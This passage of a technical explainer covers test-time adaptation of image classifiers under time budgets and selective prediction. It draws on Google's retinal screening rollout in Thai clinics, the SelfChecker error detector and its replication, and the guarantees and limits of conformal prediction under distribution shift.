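The methods' ranking also changed under time pressure when Sreeram and colleagues used a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Without a time limit, SPA, which trains the model to give the same answer for altered copies of a picture, was the best method on 13 of the 15 corruptions and averaged 70.1% accuracy. It took nearly six times as long as plain inference. Under the tightest deadline, it served 18.2% of the batches and had the lowest utility of any method, 12.2%. NEO won 81 of the 225 evaluations, more than any other method, although it never won without a time limit.

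Under a time limit, it is harder for adaptation methods to improve on this model because it starts at 55.5% accuracy. A method that serves only half the batches could not beat that even if it classified every image in them correctly.

On ImageNet-C, NEO always improved on plain inference with both networks and took almost no extra time, so plain inference was never the best choice. Plain inference was often the best choice on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt set of ordinary photographs, because adaptation takes time and can correct almost nothing there. The ResNet-50 scored 63.2% on ImageNetV2 without adaptation. With unlimited time, no method improved on that by more than a few hundredths of a point, and the largest gain in any time setting was 0.3 points, for SHOT-IM with a budget of one second. When an answer lost half its value at 50 ms, plain inference scored 62.5%, NEO 62.2%, batch statistics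 50.3% and Tent 9.8%.

### Small devices and occasional adaptation

Sreeram and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer without a powerful graphics card, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C. Plain inference took about 487 ms per batch, compared with 1.5 ms on the desktop graphics card. The methods that compute gradients took 2.7 to 6.1 times as long as plain inference on the Pi, but only about one to three times as long on the desktop card. A method that is fast enough on one machine can therefore be far too slow on another, and its slowdown relative to plain inference can also differ.

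Memory also limits adaptation, because gradient updates require storing many of the network's intermediate values until the update is finished, while plain inference can discard them layer by layer. Small devices may also receive too few images to adapt well. BoTTA, a 2025 benchmark for adaptation on such devices, includes streams with limited data and changing conditions.

A device can save time by adapting only occasionally. Tempora's eight-second budget let ETA adapt to about 140 of the 781 batches, fewer than a fifth. ETA still reached 46.9% accuracy, keeping 95% of the gain it makes with unlimited time. This works because the corruption stays the same throughout the stream. If the corruption changed from fog to snow after the model had stopped adapting, the model would still be using its updates for fog.

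### What a usable method would need

According to Sreeram and colleagues, a method fit for deployment should spend more computation on harder corruptions, finish within a set time, and leave the model performing better than it would with plain inference, whenever the method has to stop. They find that current methods lack these properties, except for those light enough to finish on time anyway.

Matching the amount of computation to the difficulty of the corruption requires estimating that difficulty without labels, which Tempora calls an open question. EATA's filters seem to be a step in this direction because they exclude many images from the updates, but they save time only if the program also skips the gradient computation for those images. The usual software doesn't skip it, so ETA took as long as Tent in these tests.

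No method can guarantee that adaptation improves the model under every shift, as the example of the two clusters of foggy photographs showed. A developer can still reduce the risk of harm, for instance by keeping the training statistics.

### Whether faster hardware would solve the problem

A faster processor helps a great deal if images keep arriving at the same rate. Doubling its speed has the same effect as doubling the interval between batches, which raised ETA's utility from 18.7% to 39.2%. With four times the interval, CMF reached 48.9%, almost its accuracy without a time limit. Answers also lose less value because they arrive sooner, while people's patience stays the same.

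But operators may prefer to use the extra speed to process more images. In Sreeram and colleagues' example of shop surveillance, one graphics card running plain inference can handle about 53 cameras at 30 frames per second. At the measured speeds, it could handle about 21 with ETA and 13 with CMF. A card twice as fast would double all three numbers, so adaptation would still reduce the number of cameras by more than half.

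An operator could also use the extra speed to run a larger source model. On the same card, the vision transformer without adaptation took 98.5 ms per batch and was 55.5% accurate on ImageNet-C, while the ResNet-50 with ETA took 97.7 ms and reached 48.4%. The result depends on which transformer is used, since the one in Alfarra and colleagues' tests scored only 29.9% without adaptation. An operator with time to spare should therefore compare adaptation with running a better model that takes equally long.

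For a single camera, filling a batch may take longer than processing it. At 30 frames per second, a batch of 64 images takes 2.1 seconds to fill, and even SAR would process it in a tenth of that time. Tempora starts the clock only when the batch is complete, so its delays exclude this wait, which a faster processor would not shorten. A robot that has to react within a fraction of a second would need much smaller batches, which make batch statistics less accurate.

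## Refusing doubtful images: retinal screening in Thai clinics

A system can also decline to classify a doubtful image and leave the case to a person. Google's classifier did this in Thai clinics, where it screened for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The disease can lead to blindness if doctors don't catch it early.

*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. The health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses typically emailed normal-looking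 photographs in batches covering several weeks, and that the specialist replied within one or two weeks. Most nurses felt able to recognise a diseased eye but could not grade the severity of the disease.

Google's classifier detected signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

### A fifth of the photographs refused

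Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics, located in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The developers had trained the classifier on high-quality scans and set it to reject any photograph below a quality threshold. It rejected more than a fifth of the photographs taken in the clinics, where nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

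When the system rejected a photograph, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing pictures.

The internet connection caused further delays, because the classifier ran on remote computers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports upload times of 60 to 90 seconds per image. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours. But the system helped when it worked well. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

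Refusal rates can vary greatly between sites. In one comparison reported by The Hospitalist, 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Some of the primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains, although all the operators had received training.

The share of photographs refused can also understate the share of patients affected. If the system refuses 20% of photographs and each patient has one taken of each eye, the share of patients with at least one refusal is 20% if both photographs are always refused together, and 36% if refusals are independent between eyes.

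### Accuracy in the national programme

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme from December 2018 to March 2020. They included 7,651 adults with diabetes who were due for screening. They excluded patients already diagnosed with severe disease and those whose eyes staff could not photograph at all. The system gave its result during the visit, and regional retina specialists also read every image as a safeguard.

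The study measured both against the judgement of a separate panel of retina specialists. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a test identifies, and specificity is the share without it whom the test clears. The figures are for vision-threatening retinopathy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's system | 91.4 (87.1–95.0) | 95.4 (94.1–96.7) |
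| Regional specialists | 84.8 (79.4–90.0) | 95.5 (94.1–96.7) |

Among 1,000 patients of whom 160 have the disease, the system would miss about 14 and the specialists about 24. Both would raise nearly the same number of false alarms. The intervals are wider than expected for 7,651 patients, so the panel probably graded only some of those patients.

The programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, because of retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Refused photographs were only one of these reasons, so they led to the referral of at most 31.5% of patients. Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a prospective study of the system's accuracy, probably this one, so the same clinics may have seen both high accuracy and frequent refusals.

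Yuan and Lee (2022) call several of the expected benefits "implied but unproven" in their comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*. One is that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to attend their referral. They also point out that specialist care may not be available to patients the system refers.

Google has since expanded the system's use. HIT Consultant (2024) reported in October that Google was licensing the model to partners in India and Thailand. The Thai partner is Perceptra, according to The Nation Thailand's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening*. Google said that the model had supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. That number doesn't measure refusals or how many patients received treatment in time.

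### Choosing how much to refuse

Selective prediction needs a score for each image and a threshold t. The system answers if the score is at least t and otherwise refers the image. Two quantities describe the result:

share answered = images with a score of at least t / all images

error among those answered = wrong answers with a score of at least t / images with a score of at least t

The score can be the classifier's confidence. In an invented example, a clinic has 1,000 labelled photographs, of which the classifier gets 60 wrong.

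| Confidence | Photographs | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 or more | 600 | 6 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 120 | 18 |
| Below 0.70 | 80 | 26 |

Raising the threshold lowers the error among the answered photographs but sends more cases to a person.

| Threshold | Answered | Referred | Wrong among answered | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 60 | 6.0% |
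| 0.70 | 920 | 80 | 34 | 3.7% |
| 0.85 | 800 | 200 | 16 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 400 | 6 | 1.0% |

Each further increase in the threshold prevents fewer errors per additional referral. The first 80 referrals prevent 26 errors, or one for every three referrals. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 prevents ten more errors with 200 more referrals, or one for every 20.

If a wrong answer does r times as much harm as an unnecessary referral, the system should refer an image when the probability of a wrong answer exceeds 1/r. With r = 20, that threshold is 5%, the average error in the 0.85 to 0.95 group. Missing a case of severe retinopathy probably does more than 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral. A false alarm does little more harm than a referral, since the patient sees a specialist either way, so a careful clinic would use different thresholds for "healthy" and "diseased".

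Google's check used image quality, which is only loosely related to whether the classifier's answer would be right. It can reject a dim photograph that the classifier would have labelled correctly, and accept a sharp photograph of an unusual eye that the classifier gets wrong. *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich, 2019) uses the classifier's output instead. Its method classifies an image and its mirrored copy, and refuses to answer if the two sets of probabilities differ too much. The method detected errors on deliberately altered images much better than it detected ordinary mistakes.

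### SelfChecker: a vote among the layers

Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, look for errors inside the network. The final layer sometimes overturns a correct result that earlier layers had already reached. Their program, SelfChecker, therefore compares the final answer with the class that each inner layer suggests:

1. Before deployment, run the training images through the network and record the values in every layer, grouped by the correct class.
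2. For every layer and class, estimate how common each combination of values is, by placing a small bell curve on each training image and adding the curves up.
3. When a new image arrives, find the class in each layer for which its values are most typical. This is the layer's vote.
4. Raise an alarm if at least half of the selected layers vote against the network's answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a network with three such layers misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 1. The layers voted 1, 6 and 6, so two of the three votes differed from the network's answer. SelfChecker selects which layers vote for each predicted class by testing all combinations on labelled validation images. It also runs a second vote to find a replacement answer, and cancels the alarm if the result matches the network's answer. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, the second vote reduced the share of correct answers that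 triggered an alarm from 13.4% to 7.1%.

SelfChecker flagged an average of 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones across ten combinations of networks and datasets. The practical effect of these rates for an operator depends on how accurate the classifier is. The table applies them to 1,000 images.

| | Classifier 95% accurate | Classifier 60% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers flagged | 30 of 50 | 242 of 400 |
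| Right answers flagged | 19 of 950 | 12 of 600 |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 61% | 95% |
| Error among the remaining answers | 2.1% | 21.2% |

With the weaker classifier, nearly every alarm is justified, but more than one in five of the answers that pass the check are still wrong. An operator who judged SelfChecker by its false alarms would think it worked best with this classifier, even though the answers that pass are the least reliable.

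The detection rate can change with the task. The ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 was only 69.5% accurate, yet SelfChecker caught 81% of its errors. With 30% of the images referred, about 8% of the remaining answers would be wrong. On clothing pictures, SelfChecker caught as few as 42% of a network's errors.

SelfChecker was much worse at correcting errors than at finding them. Using its replacement answers raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 points on datasets with ten classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. A justified alarm only requires the layers to reject the wrong class, while a correction also requires them to agree on the right one.

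### A replication with one released model

Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, tried to reproduce SelfChecker and a second checker, DeepInfer. They tested SelfChecker on the only model its developers had released, a small network with 80.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. SelfChecker flagged 63.99% of the network's wrong answers and 2.97% of its right ones, compared with 61.89% and 2.04% in the original paper. The error rate was 8.3% among the answers it did not flag, compared with 19.6% among all answers.

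This confirms the result for that model but is little evidence about other networks. Pinconschi and colleagues had to change how SelfChecker estimates densities to run it on tables of numbers, and had to modify DeepInfer to run it on images. SelfChecker also needed 32 minutes and about 41 gigabytes of memory to prepare for this small network.

Their comparison of the checkers on images is less reliable than the replication. They report similar performance for DeepInfer and SelfChecker, but say DeepInfer correctly flagged 3,938 errors. The network made only 1,955 errors on those 10,000 images, so the DeepInfer figures must measure something else. A third checker, Prophecy, caught 5% of the errors at first. After training on a balanced mix of right and wrong answers, it caught 74%, but also flagged 18% of the right answers.

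Neither paper compares these checkers with a plain confidence threshold set on the same validation images, so it is unclear whether SelfChecker is worth its extra computation. Xiao and colleagues dismiss confidence because 63% of one network's errors on CIFAR-10 had a confidence above 0.8. But overconfidence by itself only means that the threshold has to be higher. A threshold of 0.97, for example, could still work well if most right answers were above it and most errors below.

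### When the threshold no longer fits

SelfChecker and confidence thresholds both rely on the assumption that the images in use resemble those in training. Xiao and colleagues tested SelfChecker with slight random noise and found similar performance, but this is little evidence of how it would perform under stronger shifts.

A confidence threshold chosen on clean images can allow too many errors after a change of camera. Suppose a two-class classifier is calibrated on clean images, so a confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that the answer is right. A new camera then makes the features less informative without lowering the classifier's confidence, and the true odds fall to the square root of the odds implied by its confidence. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 now has odds of 4.4 to 1, so it is right 81% of the time. To bring the error at the threshold back to 5%, the operator would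 have to raise the threshold to 0.997. The confidence scores alone do not reveal the problem, because a classifier that was still calibrated could give the same scores.

A shift can also make a system refuse too many images, as the quality check did in Thailand. Fog that halves all class scores lowers confidence without changing any answers, so a system with a fixed confidence threshold would refer images that it still classifies correctly. Operators can see this failure in the rising number of referrals, which makes it easier to notice than confident errors.

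Recalibrating on clean images does not solve this, as Hekler and colleagues showed in 2025 for severe corruption. Because of the calibration trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found, a single threshold may not work for a clinic that receives both shifted and unshifted images. A threshold can also fail while accuracy stays stable. In Sui and colleagues' tests, mild corruption made confidence less reliable without lowering accuracy.

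Adaptation can also make an old confidence threshold too lenient. TPT, for example, raised CLIP's confidence more than its accuracy. Filters for unknown classes also let some images from those classes through in Li and Shelhamer's 2026 tests.

The dependable remedy is to label some images from the place of use. If a person checks 150 randomly chosen images that the system answered and finds no errors, the operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate among answered images is below 2%. This result holds only while conditions stay the same. The operator also has to repeat the check at each site, since networks in Camelyon17 with the same score at familiar hospitals ranged from chance to 95% accuracy at a new one.

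### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets the threshold by a rule that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It gives a list of possible classes instead of a single answer, and it works with any classifier:

1. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, for example 10%.
2. Take n labelled images that the classifier did not train on. Give each the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to its correct class.
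3. Sort the scores from low to high, and let q be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, list every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

The guarantee is

P(the correct class is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 labelled images and α = 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. If the new image comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor classifier produces longer lists.

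If q is 0.7, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A picture with probabilities of 0.45 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.15 for fox gets the list "cat, dog". A selective prediction system could answer only when the list has exactly one class, and refer pictures like this one.

The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it does not limit the error rate among those who get a single answer. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients with α = 10%. For 500 of them, the list contains both "healthy" and "diseased", which is always correct but useless, so the system refers them. The other 500 get a single answer, and 100 of those answers, or one in five, are wrong. The list still contains the correct class for 900 of the 1,000 patients, as guaranteed. The method could also miss most diseased patients if they were rare. Applying the rule separately to each class prevents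 this, but requires enough labelled images of the disease.

This argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled images and the new one is equally likely. Independent images from one unchanging source satisfy it. If the labelled images come from a well-lit hospital and the new one from a dim clinic, the new score is more likely to be high and the argument fails. If 35% of the clinic's images have scores above q, the correct class will be on the list for only 65% of them. This failure may not show up as longer lists, because a confidently wrong prediction still produces a list with one class.

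The chance that the list contains the correct class can fall by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This limit is usually too loose to be useful, because the distance between clean and noisy pictures is close to one. Lin and colleagues' bound for SuperStAR has the same problem.

Under covariate shift, the operator can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the kinds of labelled images that are more common at the new site. This requires knowing the correct weights, and it fails if the labelled set contains no images of such a kind, such as dim photographs.

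### Who bears the cost

A system that refuses doubtful images needs a well-chosen threshold and someone with time to handle the refused cases. Thailand's 60% target meant screening 2.7 million people a year. If the system refused images from a fifth of them and all those patients went to the country's 200 retinal specialists, each specialist would see 2,700 extra patients a year, or about 11 per working day. The specialists would have far fewer photographs to read, but examining a patient in person takes longer than reading a photograph.

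The referral rule also shifted part of the burden from the clinic to patients, who had to travel if the system refused their photograph. Under the old system, the clinic sent the photograph away and the patient usually went home. Patients may also miss the referral appointment, in which case a refusal can have the same result as a missed diagnosis. In the comparison reported by The Hospitalist, the rate of follow-up appointments was 58% in primary care and 80% in the specialty clinics.

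Clinics can avoid many of these journeys without changing the classifier. They could send refused photographs to a remote specialist, as before. They could also let nurses decide in borderline cases, an option that Google's team considered with local staff, according to MIT Technology Review. Better lighting and eye drops that widen the pupil can prevent some refusals.

Runtime correction usually needs no labels, but it takes computing time and often a batch of similar images. If it works, it spares the patient the journey. Its errors are harder to notice, because the patient gets an ordinary-looking answer and has no reason to seek a second opinion. For example, a diffusion model could remove the few small spots that are sometimes the only sign of early retinopathy.

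A clinic could correct only the images that it would otherwise refuse. Suppose it refuses 200 of 1,000 photographs, and correction makes 80 of these good enough to classify, saving 80 referrals. If a wrong answer does as much harm as 20 unnecessary referrals, correction is worthwhile only if the classifier gets fewer than 4 of the 80 wrong. To find out, the clinic would need labels for such photographs, which are the hardest for specialists to grade.
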